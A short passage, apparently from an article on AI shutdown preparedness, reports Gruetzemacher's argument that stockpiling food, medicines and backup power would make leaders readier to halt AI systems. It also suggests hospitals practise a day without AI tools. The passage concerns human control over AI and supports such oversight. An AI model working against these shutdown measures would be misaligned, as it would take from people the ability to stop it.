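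Customers can also reduce the harm from a mistaken halt. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. On a smaller scale, a hospital could practise working for a day without its AI tools.
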